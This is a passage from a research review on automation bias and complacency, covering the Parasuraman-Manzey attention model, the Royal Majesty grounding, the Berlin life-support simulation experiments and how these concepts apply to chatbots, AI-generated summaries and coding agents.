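The same difference applies to advice from machines. A radiologist who thinks a program is better than they are at finding tumours may come to believe that a marked spot is a tumour. Another may believe the spot is healthy but order a biopsy because the hospital requires a written explanation from anyone who overrules the program. The second radiologist is deferring to the hospital, although the instruction comes from the program.

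Having to explain a decision can also encourage people to think independently. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, a paper on managers, predicts that people under more pressure to justify a judgement will analyse the available information more critically. Radiologists might scrutinise the program's advice more and obey it less if their hospital made them explain every decision, whether or not they followed the program.

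People don't always rely on a machine they believe is an expert. In 2002, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues reported three experiments in which nearly 275 students did a visual detection task with help from either a human or an automated aid. The students initially expected the machine to do better than the human. But in practice they generally preferred to rely on themselves, and they were more likely to underuse the automated aid than the human one.

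Dzindolet and colleagues suggested that this happens because people expect automation to be almost perfect, so its errors stand out. The students interviewed about AI in 2026 showed the reverse pattern, trusting human experts more but relying more on AI.

### Four tests

To help separate these influences, researchers can present the machine's output as a human's, vary the machine's accuracy, make contrary evidence easier or harder to see, and remove social pressure. The table shows the expected change in reliance, based on the definitions and experiments above.

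| Influence | Call the machine a human | Make it less accurate | Show contrary evidence plainly | Remove social pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automation bias through a skipped search | Little change if any ready answer will do | Little change until the user notices errors | Large fall | Little change |
| Sensible use of advice | No change if the human is equally accurate | Fall in line with accuracy, once known | Fall in line with the evidence | No change |
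| Algorithm appreciation | Fall | Fall once errors are visible, perhaps too far | Some fall | Little change |
| Belief in the machine's expertise | Fall, unless the human seems equally expert | Fall once the user learns of it | Little change if the belief is strong | Little change |
| Anchoring | Little change | Some pull remains, even from a random number | Some pull remains | Little change |
| Obedience | Depends on the human's rank | No change while the order stands | Little change | Large fall |

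The false mark case, in which a radiologist orders a biopsy of healthy tissue because a program marked it, shows how the tests would work.

For the relabelling test, the hospital could tell radiologists that a colleague had made the mark. If they then ordered fewer biopsies, the belief that the mark came from a machine would partly explain the earlier number. If they ordered just as many, algorithm appreciation would be unlikely, but they might still be using the mark as a shortcut. Mosier and Skitka's account concerns automated aids, though people can take the same shortcut with a colleague's opinion.

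To vary accuracy, researchers could tell radiologists that the program's marks were random. A sensible user would then ignore them, and so would someone who had followed the program because of its expertise. If random marks still made radiologists more likely to see tumours, that would suggest something like anchoring. But a mark also draws the eye, and a radiologist who looks longer at healthy tissue may find something suspicious there without being influenced by any opinion.

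The evidence test is harder to apply here because the contrary evidence is in the image, which the radiologist has already looked at. Researchers could add an older scan that shows the same spot unchanged for five years. Radiologists who had let the mark replace a closer look, and those who had given the program reasonable weight, should now usually judge the scan normal. Those who still ordered a biopsy might be overestimating the program's expertise or obeying a rule.

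To distinguish the last two, the hospital could ask the radiologist for an opinion off the record. A radiologist who then calls the spot healthy ordered the biopsy because of pressure, whereas one who calls it a tumour believes that it is one, so removing the pressure will not help.

None of these tests can establish why a radiologist made a particular past decision, because someone who has seen a scan under one condition can't see it fresh under the other three. Researchers would have to randomly assign many radiologists to the four conditions and compare how often each group ordered a biopsy. Even then, the same group average could include some radiologists who obeyed the system, some who believed its advice and some who barely looked at the scan.

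The boundary between obedience and automation bias is fairly sharp, because someone who obeys can know that the output is wrong. Accepting an output without searching for other information is also clearly different from weighing advice after a search. Algorithm appreciation differs in kind from automation bias because it is a preference between sources, which a person can have while still checking everything carefully.

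The other boundaries are matters of degree. A radiologist can search a little less because of a mark, or give it slightly more weight than its record deserves, and there is no set point at which advice-taking becomes automation bias. Anchoring and sensible averaging can produce the same revised estimate. Belief in expertise is also hard to separate from obedience when the people giving the orders know the most.

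## The integrated attention model of complacency and bias

Complacency is more closely related to automation bias than anchoring or obedience is, but for years researchers generally treated the two separately. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and proposed a single model that links them mainly through attention.

### From tendency to error

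The model begins with a person's complacency potential towards a particular system. This potential depends on the person's attitude to technology, the system's reliability and whether that reliability stays constant.

Whether a high complacency potential affects what a person does depends on how much other work competes for their attention and on their state, such as how tired they are. This part of the model allows for the 1993 finding that people watched the gauges almost perfectly when they had no other task.

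When conditions are unfavourable, the tendency becomes an attentional bias. The person gives less attention to the information needed to verify the system, or attends to it selectively. This includes looking at the information without processing it.

The person's situation awareness then falls, meaning they know less about what is going on. This has no visible effect while the system works, but if the system fails, they may make an omission or commission error, possibly years after their attention first lapsed.

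### Two feedback loops

The outcome of this sequence also changes the complacency potential at the start. The potential rises after uneventful use, because the person has saved effort by not checking and has come to no harm, so they check even less next time. Psychologists call this learned carelessness, an idea that Dieter Frey and Stefan Schulz-Hardt developed in the 1990s to explain why people who repeatedly take a risk without being harmed stop looking out for it.

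Lüdtke and Möbus (2005), in *A Case Study for Using a Cognitive Model of Learned Carelessness*, had already turned the idea into software. Their program starts with the correct procedure for operating an autopilot and degrades it in ways that learned carelessness might. For example, a pilot who always finds the same mode selected might stop checking it. A second program searches exhaustively for errors that the degraded procedure could cause. Lüdtke and Möbus tried the method on the autopilot of a Piper Cheyenne, a small twin-engined aircraft, at Lufthansa's flight training centre.

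The other loop works in the opposite direction. When a person experiences a failure, their complacency potential falls and they pay more attention.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and the first loop would help explain why. Practice with a system that works is uneventful use, so it should make complacency worse. By the same reasoning, training should include system failures.

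### Three years on the bridge

The Royal Majesty entered service in June 1992, and for the next three years its crew normally steered by GPS. The NTSB thought GPS's good record might have persuaded the officers that they no longer needed the traditional comparison of two independent sources, which would be an example of learned carelessness.

The GPS sometimes failed, in episodes the officers called "chopping". Interference or an obstructed view of the satellites made the calculated position unreliable, and the map on the radar screen jumped about. The receiver chirped and displayed DR and SOL, and the autopilot's position alarm usually sounded. The trouble generally lasted a few minutes. The officers found by trial and error that they could keep the map usable by switching the autopilot to another mode before acknowledging the alarm.

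According to the model, these failures should have made the officers less complacent. They may have made the officers less complacent about the GPS, but they also gave them reason to think that bad GPS data would always set off an alarm. The NTSB suggested that the officers had come to depend on the alarm, which was only a backup, instead of looking for DR and SOL on the receiver. Wiener and Renwick Curry had warned in 1980 about relying on a backup in this way.

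The same experience could therefore have lowered the officers' complacency about one device and raised it about another. A model with a single complacency potential for "the system" can't represent this unless someone first decides whether the system is the receiver, the alarm or the whole bridge. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, similarly found that people who had experienced missed alarms in training became less complacent about the alarms but not about the same aid's diagnoses.

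In February 1995 the cruise line moved the antenna to reduce the chopping, and the crew complained about it much less. The move improved the equipment but also gave the officers fewer reminders that the GPS could fail.

Four months later the antenna cable separated. The officers kept copying positions from a screen about three inches high that also displayed DR and SOL. They had seen these letters before, but all of them testified that they had not seen them during their watches. The crew noticed the letters immediately after the grounding. This is a good example of looking without seeing, because the officers knew what the letters meant and were looking at the screen that displayed them.

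For more than 34 hours the officers recognised no consequence of the failure. Each hourly position fell on the planned track and must have looked like another success. The model distinguishes a working system from a failing one, but people can learn only from what they notice, so a silent failure can keep increasing complacency just as a working system does.

Other facts about the voyage fit the model less well. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for attention, but the officers do not seem to have been busy. The weather was clear, the second officer had two lookouts, and an officer could do most of the work from a seat at the console. The NTSB blamed passive monitoring and ruled out fatigue. The case could still fit the model if boredom counts as part of an operator's state. But if both too much work and too little can turn complacency potential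 into neglect, the model rules out very little.

The second officer's use of the integrated bridge system is also hard to explain with the model. He joined the ship on 1 May 1995 and had been aboard for less than six weeks. It was his first ship with such a system, so the three uneventful years cannot explain how he used it. He had trained for two weeks with the navigator and one with the chief officer, and may have picked up their habits. The model's loops describe what a person learns from their own experience of a machine, but people can also learn carelessness from colleagues.

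### The case for joining the two concepts

Parasuraman and Manzey had a conceptual argument for the model as well as an empirical one. Suppose an aid that should announce engine faults fails to announce one. A pilot who misses the fault has made an omission error, which Mosier and Skitka would call automation bias. But the pilot has also failed to notice that an automated system was not doing its job, as did the people who missed the gauge faults in 1993. The difference is mostly whether one describes the equipment as a decision aid or as automation to supervise.

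Commission errors, in which a person acts on an aid's wrong advice, also often begin with too little attention. Many people who make these errors never check the advice, so they neglect information that would have exposed the failure.

Parasuraman and Manzey left out of their model two kinds of error that researchers have called automation bias. In the first, a person notices and understands contrary evidence but wrongly discounts it, even though they paid attention. In the second, a person relies on an aid because they don't know enough to check it. A driver who can't read the local road signs, for example, can't check the aid by looking at them more often.

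The second officer's errors show how close the cases the model excludes can be to those it covers. He knew he had not seen the buoy, but reasoned that the radar might not have picked it up. That looks like discounting, which falls outside the model. He also never compared the GPS with the Loran-C, and he left his radar on its six-mile range when the twelve-mile range would have shown Nantucket. Those are failures to verify, which the model is meant to explain.

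### Overlap and identity

In their model, Parasuraman and Manzey claimed that complacency and automation bias overlap, which is a weaker claim than that they are the same thing. They called the two "different manifestations of overlapping automation-induced phenomena" and wrote that automation bias "also" depends on attention. Overlap requires only that some errors result from both, not that every case of one is a case of the other.

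The apparent size of the overlap depends on which cases the model leaves out. Suppose 100 people follow a wrong recommendation. Sixty never checked it, 25 checked and dismissed what they found, and 15 did not know how to check. Lack of attention accounts for all the cases the model includes, but only 60 of the 100 errors. The model includes no estimate of the real proportions, which probably differ greatly between a cockpit and a hospital.

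The overlap is probably greater for omission errors, but still incomplete. For example, a reader who sees a cancer but decides against a recall because the program did not mark it was attending to the right place.

The exclusions are reasonable, since a theory of attention need not explain errors that have other causes. But because of them, the model cannot be evidence that automation bias is always a failure of attention. Showing that would require also counting the errors people make when they discount evidence or lack knowledge.

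Automation bias and complacency also differ when attention is the cause, at least as defined here. Using an output as a shortcut is always automation bias, but it is complacency only if some standard requires more checking.

### What the model predicts

Some of the model's predictions are testable. If an operator neglects a machine because of other work, reducing that work should improve their monitoring even if their opinion of the machine stays the same. People should verify more after discovering a failure. Someone who scores high on a complacency questionnaire should make more errors when busy but not necessarily when idle, so a weak correlation between scores and errors would not refute the model.

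The model's predictions about change over time are much less definite, because the two loops have opposite effects and Parasuraman and Manzey did not specify how strong either one is. In Bagheri and Jamieson's experiment, monitoring got worse at first and later recovered. The first loop could explain the decline and the second the recovery, but the model could have explained a steady decline equally well.

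A simple calculation shows why the missing numbers matter. It is one way of filling in the model and does not come from Parasuraman and Manzey. Suppose that an operator leaves an output unchecked with probability *p*, that the system is wrong in a fraction *r* of uses, and that the operator discovers an error only by checking. Each use in which they discover no error raises *p* by 1 per cent of the distance between *p* and 1. Each error they discover halves *p*. The average change in *p* per use is then

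0.01(1 − *p*)[1 − *r*(1 − *p*)] − 0.5*p* × *r*(1 − *p*).

The loops balance where this equals zero, which (apart from *p* = 1) gives

*p* = 0.01(1 − *r*)/(0.49*r*).

If the system is wrong once in 10 uses, the operator settles at leaving about 18 per cent of outputs unchecked. If it is wrong once in 20, they leave about 39 per cent unchecked. If it is wrong less than once in 50, the formula gives a value above 1, so the loops never balance and the operator drifts towards checking nothing. The correcting loop weakens as the operator becomes more careless, because they discover fewer errors when they check less.

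The threshold depends entirely on the assumed strengths. If discovering an error reduced *p* by only a tenth instead of a half, users would drift towards not checking at all with any system that was wrong less than once in 10 uses. Without measurements of the two loops, a hospital can't use the model to predict whether its staff will settle into a sensible routine or stop checking altogether.

Later work has tried to make the concept of complacency more precise. Wickens (2021) included a computational model of it in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a NASA talk in tribute to Parasuraman. The title refers to an analogy between automation and a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. It illustrates the trade-off between how much automation helps when it is right and how much it harms when it fails.

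But even a model that predicted exactly how often people check would not show that they check too little. An operator who checks less and less may be careless, or may have learned correctly that the system hardly ever fails. Distinguishing learned carelessness from accurate learning requires a standard for how much attention is enough.

Parasuraman and Manzey recognised this and wanted researchers to measure attention directly, instead of inferring it from errors, and to compare it with a normative model of how much attention the task needed. The Royal Majesty case shows how hard it can be to measure attention. An eye-tracker would probably have recorded the officers looking at the GPS receiver every hour, but it could not have shown that they took in the position and not the two short codes on the same screen.

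## Do complacency and bias share one mechanism? The evidence

If Parasuraman and Manzey's model is right, the same kind of lapse in attention should often lead people to miss silent failures and to follow wrong advice. To test this, researchers have to record what people looked at before each kind of error and check whether they took it in.

### Eyes on the display

In an experiment that Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman published in 2005, air traffic controllers worked with and without an aid that warned them when two aircraft were going to come too close together. The aid failed to warn them of one conflict. Controllers who missed that conflict had looked at the radar less with the aid than without it. This fits the model well, as does Bagheri and Jamieson's finding that people with very reliable automation looked at the gauges less.

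In 1997, Duley, Westerman and colleagues laid the automated gauges over the joystick task, so that people following the moving target had the gauges in front of them. The complacency effect remained, which suggests that people don't miss failures only because they are looking elsewhere.

One explanation is that people had the gauges in view but were not paying attention to them. Psychologists call a failure to notice something in plain sight inattentional blindness. Duley and colleagues' result suggests this but doesn't prove it, because people following a target look mainly at the target and may see a nearby pointer only at the edge of their vision. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, cite a more direct case from a flight simulator, in which pilots looked at the indicator showing their flight management system's mode and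 still made an error about the mode.

These findings concern monitoring. To show that commission errors have the same cause, researchers needed a task in which an aid gives advice and a computer records whether people check the advice.

### The life-support simulation

Manzey's group in Berlin used AutoCAMS, the simulated life-support system from its research on fatigue. An aid diagnoses faults such as a leaking valve or a broken sensor. A repair takes 60 seconds, and the fault remains if the operator orders the wrong one. The operator also has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute.

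Each reading the operator clicks on stays visible for ten seconds. The researchers worked out beforehand which readings were needed for each fault. The simplest faults took two readings and others took three or four. The most complex took two readings and two test adjustments to the system, because the readings alone fitted two different faults.

An operator's verification score is the share of these necessary steps that they complete between the alarm and the repair order. Participants first learned to diagnose the faults by hand. The researchers then told them the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check its diagnoses before ordering repairs.

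The score avoids the circular reasoning in earlier research because it measures how much a person checked, regardless of whether they made an error. But a click shows only that a reading was on the screen, not that the person took it in.

### Two experiments from 2008

In an experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 21 per cent of the participants followed the aid when it gave a wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues report that these participants had generally checked the aid's diagnoses less thoroughly than the others. Few people followed the wrong diagnosis after opening all the information they needed to check it.

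The second experiment, by Bahner and colleagues, produced far more errors. Of the 23 people in the analysis, 17 (74 per cent) followed the wrong diagnosis. (Parasuraman and Manzey's review gives 18 out of 24, but Bahner and colleagues excluded one participant for not following instructions.) About 80 per cent of these errors came after incomplete checking.

People who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis had been checking less even before the aid went wrong. On the first nine faults, all of which the aid diagnosed correctly, they opened 49 per cent of the relevant readings on average, compared with 89 per cent for people who later caught the wrong diagnosis. This is some of the best evidence for the model, because the habit of checking too little preceded the commission error.

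The same experiment also provides evidence against a single mechanism. Besides giving one wrong diagnosis, the aid failed to announce two faults. About half the participants had met unannounced faults during training. Only 18 per cent of them overlooked the first unannounced fault in the test, compared with 80 per cent of those who had only been told that failures might occur. But the two groups were about equally likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. People who made one kind of error were also no more likely to make the other, and Bahner and colleagues concluded that omission and commission errors are independent.

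The second part of that argument is weak because only six people caught the wrong diagnosis. If one of those six (17 per cent) had overlooked the first unannounced fault, compared with nine of the 15 who followed the wrong diagnosis (60 per cent), even that large a difference would not have been statistically significant.

The training result is firmer, but a single mechanism could still explain it. A driver who once ran out of petrol because of a faulty fuel gauge will watch the fuel more carefully, but may still follow the navigation app without thinking. Inattention is the problem in both cases, but the driver has learned to be careful with only one instrument. The participants seem to have learned in the same way, one function at a time, so inattention could still cause both errors.

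A later experiment with 45 people supports the same conclusion. They trained with automation that was either fully reliable, prone to missing faults or prone to misdiagnosing them. A week later, they all encountered one missed fault and one wrong diagnosis. People who had trained with automation that missed faults were still very likely to follow the wrong diagnosis, so that experience had not made them wary of diagnoses.

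### Checking everything and still following the aid

The 2012 paper by Manzey and colleagues complicates the picture, because many of the people who followed wrong advice had checked it.

In its first experiment, 42 engineering students each used one of three versions of the aid. One gave only a diagnosis, another added a list of things to do, and a third carried out the whole repair once the student approved it. Another 14 students worked without an aid. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong.

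Eighteen of the 42 students followed the wrong diagnosis, with no significant difference between the three versions. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the fault correctly, so it was not especially hard.

Only seven of the 18 had checked incompletely, while the other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Students who followed the aid had not opened a significantly smaller share of the necessary readings than students who caught the error, whereas in 2008 the shares were 49 and 89 per cent.

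Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the readings contradicted the aid. Those who followed the aid spent about as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues inferred that these students still opened the readings as a routine but had stopped paying attention to them.

The timing alone cannot establish this. The comparison grouped the 11 students with the seven who had checked incompletely. Students may also have slowed down because they had noticed the error and then had to work out the real fault. Someone who saw a contradictory reading and dismissed it at once would not have slowed down much either. To separate these possibilities, the researchers had to find out what the students knew when they decided.

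### Three causes of one error

In the second experiment, 88 other students used the version of the aid that carried out repairs. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the critical wrong diagnosis. The student then had to report what the aid had proposed, which readings they had opened and how those readings compared with each other.

Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis:

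- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen.
- One had opened them all, reported them correctly and followed the aid anyway. He could not give a clear reason.

Manzey and colleagues distinguish three causes of commission errors: incomplete checking, looking at information without taking it in, and discounting evidence that one has taken in.

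Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall the necessary readings, compared with four of the five who opened everything and still followed the aid. If recall were unrelated to following the aid, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 5,000 times.

That still leaves some doubt about when the information was lost. A student who notices that a reading contradicts the aid has a reason to remember it, so catching the error could explain some of the difference in memory. Three of the four who failed said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, although it had been much lower. They may never have taken in the figure, or they may have registered it briefly and then misremembered it to fit the diagnosis, like the pilots who remembered signs of a fire that had not been there. In either case, they had not knowingly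 overruled the evidence.

The split does not fit well with the distinction that Jovchevski and colleagues draw between weak and strong automation bias. The four students who looked at the evidence without noticing what it showed had neither form. Their bias was not weak, because they consulted the evidence, and it was not strong, because they were unaware of what it showed. Jovchevski and colleagues associate the weak form with negligence, but it would also be harsh to call these students negligent, since they had carried out every check they were told to.

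The table shows how the errors divide in the three experiments that give a breakdown.

| Experiment | People with the aid | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Had checked incompletely | Had opened everything necessary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 17 | About 80% | About 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 | 18 | 7 (39%) | 11 (61%) |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 88 | 11 | 6 (55%) | 5 (45%) |

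All three studies used the same simulation and similar students, yet the rate of following wrong advice ranged from about one in eight to three in four. The share of errors that came after complete checking ranged from a fifth to three-fifths. Because the results varied this much under similar conditions, none of these proportions can be assumed to hold in a hospital or a cockpit.

Only a single student discounted the evidence. One in 11 is 9 per cent, but the exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0 to 41 per cent. The sample is therefore too small to show whether discounting is rare or accounts for as many as two in five commission errors.

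The task also gave students little opportunity to discount the evidence. They had practised diagnosing faults by hand for about four hours and passed a 45-minute test, and the readings clearly contradicted the aid. This is useful in an experiment about attention because it rules out ignorance as an explanation. A radiologist looking at a faint shadow, however, has much more room to see the evidence, doubt it and defer to the program. The Berlin experiments show that inattention can cause commission errors even in well-trained people, but not that it causes most of them elsewhere.

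An earlier paper, *Misuse of automation* by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, covers the same 88 students and reports the same division into six, four and one, so the two papers count as one experiment. *Misuse of automation* describes students who checked more than others because of what had happened earlier in the session as less "complacent", while the 2012 paper describes them as less "biased". Neither word is wrong, but using them interchangeably assumes much of the overlap that the experiments were meant to test.

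### The effect of an earlier failure

Half of the 88 students encountered a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and the other half encountered none until the end. The final wrong diagnosis came after either five or 20 correct ones.

Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. So one early failure seems to have protected students well, as the model predicts, although the comparison rests on only 11 errors.

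The researchers tracked trust and checking over time in the two groups that had the longer session. Students who had seen no failure trusted the aid more and more over the first three half-hour blocks, but their trust fell sharply when it failed. For those who saw a failure at the start, trust dropped immediately and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover.

Their checking did not decline as their trust returned. Throughout the session they opened 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0 per cent for students who had seen no failure. Trust ratings would therefore have been a poor guide to the students' behaviour by the end, as they have been in other research.

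The results gave less support to the other half of the model, that uneventful use makes people careless. If it does, students should have followed the wrong diagnosis more often after 20 correct diagnoses than after five. Among those who had seen no earlier failure, six of 22 followed it after five correct diagnoses and three of 22 after 20. This difference is the opposite of what the model implies, but it was not significant. Students also did not open significantly fewer of the necessary readings as the session went on.

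Manzey and colleagues nevertheless concluded that both feedback loops had influenced checking and the risk of error. Their data support the loop in which failure makes people more careful, but the loop in which success makes them careless appears only in the trust ratings. A two-hour session that starts with a warning and has researchers recording every click may be too short and too closely supervised to produce the carelessness of someone who has used a machine for years.

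### Wrong advice and missing advice

People most naturally read the study by Wickens and colleagues as evidence for two mechanisms. It also used a process-control simulation, in which the aid worked perfectly for several trials. Then, without warning, the aid gave one group incorrect advice and another group no advice. A control group worked without an aid from the start.

Wrong advice reduced the accuracy of people's diagnoses far more than missing advice did. When the aid stopped giving advice, people mostly took longer. Wickens and colleagues conclude that automation bias, their name for the effect of wrong advice, is a more serious problem than complacency.

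The experiment shows that the two failures have different consequences, but not that people were in different states of mind when they encountered them. The same lapse of attention could cause many errors after one failure and mainly delays after the other. For example, a run of perfect advice might lead 40 per cent of people in each of two groups to stop thinking about the readings. If the aid then gives the first group a wrong diagnosis, those 40 per cent accept it. If it gives the second group no diagnosis, the inattentive 40 per cent must start working out the answer for themselves, and most of them get there late.

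The same reasoning applies to the 45-person experiment described above, in which operators made many more errors when the automation misdiagnosed a fault than when it missed one.

Two mechanisms could also produce these results. Wrong advice may, for example, change how a person interprets an ambiguous reading, which inattention alone would not do. An experiment could test this by comparing people who follow wrong advice with people who receive no advice, recording which readings they open and what they can recall of them. If those who follow wrong advice attend to the readings just as well as those who receive none, inattention cannot explain their errors. If both groups attend equally badly, one mechanism would be enough to explain the results.

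Until someone does that, the most defensible conclusion is that omission errors and many commission errors in these simulations both involve people withdrawing attention from information they could have used. This is enough to support the overlap the model claims. But some students discounted evidence, and some were careful about alarms and careless about diagnoses, so inattention is not the only cause of these errors, and it can vary between tasks in the same person.

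### A model of where people look

More recent work has used modelling to study the question. Wickens's 2021 NASA talk describes an experiment in which people steered a simulated robotic arm past obstacles. Some worked by hand, some had a line on the screen showing the best path, and some had an autopilot that followed the line. After hours of practice and six trials in which the automation worked perfectly, the line led into a table and the warning about nearby obstacles also failed.

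People with the autopilot did best while it worked and worst when it failed. Wickens attributes this to complacency, meaning that people with more automation looked less at the process it controlled. The accompanying model uses SEEV to predict where people look, and according to the talk, the model accurately predicted how much performance would drop when the automation failed.

The automation in this experiment failed by giving wrong guidance, which the 2015 paper would have classed as a cause of automation bias. If a model of where people look can predict the damage done by wrong guidance, that supports the attentional account of both complacency and bias. The support is limited, because such a model cannot represent people who look at the right place but fail to take in what is there.

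In a second experiment from the talk, 48 people with experience of air traffic control used an aid that recommended ways to keep aircraft apart. The first time the aid failed, it recommended a manoeuvre that would have brought an aircraft into conflict with another. Half the participants had an extra display showing the aircraft from the side, which let them see altitudes at a glance. They coped much better with the failure. This is some evidence that people don't generally follow bad advice despite understanding the evidence against it. But the participants without the display were short of information as well as attention, and Parasuraman and Manzey's model leaves out people who rely on an aid because they can't check it.

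### Whether the Berlin standard answers Moray

Manzey and colleagues in Berlin took up Moray's demand for a standard of how much checking is right. They borrow the word "eutactic" for their standard, which requires the operator to open every reading needed to confirm a diagnosis. They set it before the experiment, which is much better than counting missed failures afterwards.

The standard does not account for how long checking takes or how often the aid is wrong, so under it, complete verification is always right.

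A rough calculation shows how the time needed for checking might make it better not to check. In the first experiment of 2012, the aid was wrong once in 19 faults. When students had the aid's help, they took between 21 and 29 seconds on average to order the correct repair. Suppose that 15 seconds of this went on checking. Checking all 19 diagnoses would then take 285 seconds, or nearly five minutes, to catch one error. A wrong repair order wastes a minute and leaves the operator to control the system by hand for longer. If only the operator's time mattered, and a wrong repair used up less than 285 seconds of it, the ideal operator would not check at all.

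In a real spacecraft, a wrong repair might leave the crew without oxygen, so complete checking is easily worth 15 seconds and is the right standard. In the experiment, no astronaut's life was at stake, and the standard came from an instruction. A student who skipped a check had disobeyed the researchers, but the score doesn't show whether the student had also checked less than an ideal monitor would.

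The students checked somewhat less when checking took more effort. They completed 97.6 per cent of the necessary steps for the simplest faults, 93.1 per cent for those of medium complexity and 91.1 per cent for the most complex. On the most complex faults, students whose aid carried out repairs skipped more steps than the others, mainly the test adjustments, which took the most work. In terms of the pump example, they checked less where *k* was higher. This may have been carelessness or a sensible response to the effort involved.

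Whether the students were complacent also depends on which readings the standard includes. Besides the necessary readings, the researchers identified a larger set of relevant ones, which were useful for checking a diagnosis but not essential. As the first experiment went on, students opened fewer of the relevant readings but about as many of the necessary ones. This counts as growing complacency if the standard is the larger set, but as learning to check efficiently if it is only the necessary readings. Manzey and colleagues interpret it the second way.

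Moray's standard also concerns how often people look, and the Berlin results show a limit of any such standard. In the first experiment, 11 students opened everything and still followed the wrong diagnosis. They scored as perfect monitors on that fault, and an employer who audited their work by counting clicks would have found nothing to correct. If they looked at the information without taking it in, they completed the search but did not weigh the evidence, so their error was automation bias as defined here but not a failure to look often enough.

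## Do the concepts fit generative AI?

In the Berlin experiments, the researchers could list in advance the readings that would confirm or refute each diagnosis. Nobody can draw up such a list for generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, because the same person may ask a chatbot about a tax rule and later about a rash.

Most of the older research assumed that the machine had one fixed task and that someone, if only the experimenter, knew roughly how reliable it was. It also assumed that people could check the machine against independent readings, and that its output was either a signal, like a warning light, or a recommendation, like a diagnosis.

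### Four assumptions and three uses

The table shows whether these assumptions hold for a chatbot's answer, a summary of a document the user already has, and a coding agent that works unattended for an hour. A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files and run commands.

| Assumption | Chatbot's answer | Summary of a document at hand | Coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
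| Fixed task | No, each question is a new task | Mostly, but what matters in the document depends on the reader's purpose | No, the user sets a goal and the steps vary |
| Roughly known reliability | No, it varies with the subject and the wording | Partly, since the user can compare a few summaries with the originals | Partly, since tests reveal some errors |
| Independent readings | Sometimes, but the user has to find them | Yes, the document | Yes for the code, but some actions leave no trace in it |
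| Signal or recommendation | No, a text with many claims | No, a selection of claims | No, finished work and actions already taken |

A chatbot's reliability is hard to judge from experience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the abilities of leading systems "jagged" because the systems did well at some hard tasks and failed at some that look simpler. A user who has seen a chatbot answer difficult questions correctly therefore can't assume that it will get easy ones right.

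Even the wording of a question can affect how cautiously a model answers. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four language models data in which two things were correlated but nothing showed that one caused the other. When the question was academic, each model withheld a causal conclusion in 92 to 100 per cent of its answers. When the question asked for practical advice on the same data, each did so in 7 to 18 per cent. A manager who had tested a model with academic questions would have had good evidence that it was cautious, but that evidence would have misled them about its practical advice.

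### Unread summaries and invented sources

Automation bias describes well what happens when someone acts on a half-page AI-generated summary of a long report without reading the report. The summary replaces the person's own effort to find and weigh the information, and the definition covers prose output as well as warning lights.

The division into omission and commission errors fits less well. Suppose a lease lets either party leave on 30 days' notice after the first year, and an AI summary reads "either party may leave on 30 days' notice". The summary is false because it leaves out a condition. A tenant who relies on it and gives notice in the third month has acted on wrong output, which is a commission error, and has missed a condition that the system did not mention, which is an omission error. Researchers who assign missing advice to complacency and wrong advice to automation bias would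 have to put this mistake under both.

Fully checking a summary can also take as long as reading the original report, which cancels the time the summary was supposed to save. Looking up only a few claims is faster, but if two of a summary's 20 claims are false and the reader looks up five at random, the chance of finding at least one false claim is only about 45 per cent. This method is also unlikely to reveal what the summary left out, because finding omissions usually requires reading the report.

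Accepting a summary without checking it is automation bias if the term means a way of deciding, but it is overreliance only when the stakes justify the effort of checking. The stakes may not justify it if the reader would otherwise have ignored the report.

In the false citation example, a reader copies an invented reference from a chatbot. This is automation bias, because the chatbot's output replaced a search of the library catalogue. It is also overreliance, because the search would have taken only a minute. It isn't complacency, because the reader had no running process to monitor.

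The reader also had no earlier opinion for the chatbot to distort. This is a problem if automation bias means the extra errors people make because they have an aid, though not if it means using an aid in place of a search. Without the chatbot, this reader might have left the reference out, found a real one, or copied a bad one from a website. A researcher must choose one of these outcomes as the comparison before counting extra errors.

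According to Okumura, a language model's advice differs from older automated advice in two ways. It comes with a fluent explanation, which makes it more credible, and it sounds the same on every subject, including those where the user has no procedure for checking it. Pilots learn which instruments to check for an engine fire, but few people have learned an equivalent routine for everything they might ask a chatbot.

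### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, propose the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, as if it were one's own. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, which means deliberately handing over a particular mental task, as when someone uses a calculator and goes on reasoning with the result.

They tested the idea with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

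In the first experiment, 359 people each solved seven such puzzles. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, with a short explanation either way. People with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles.

| | Correct answers | Followed the chatbot, when consulted |
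| --- | --- | --- |
| No chatbot | 45.8% | – |
| Chatbot correct | 71.0% | 92.7% |
| Chatbot wrong | 31.5% | 79.8% |

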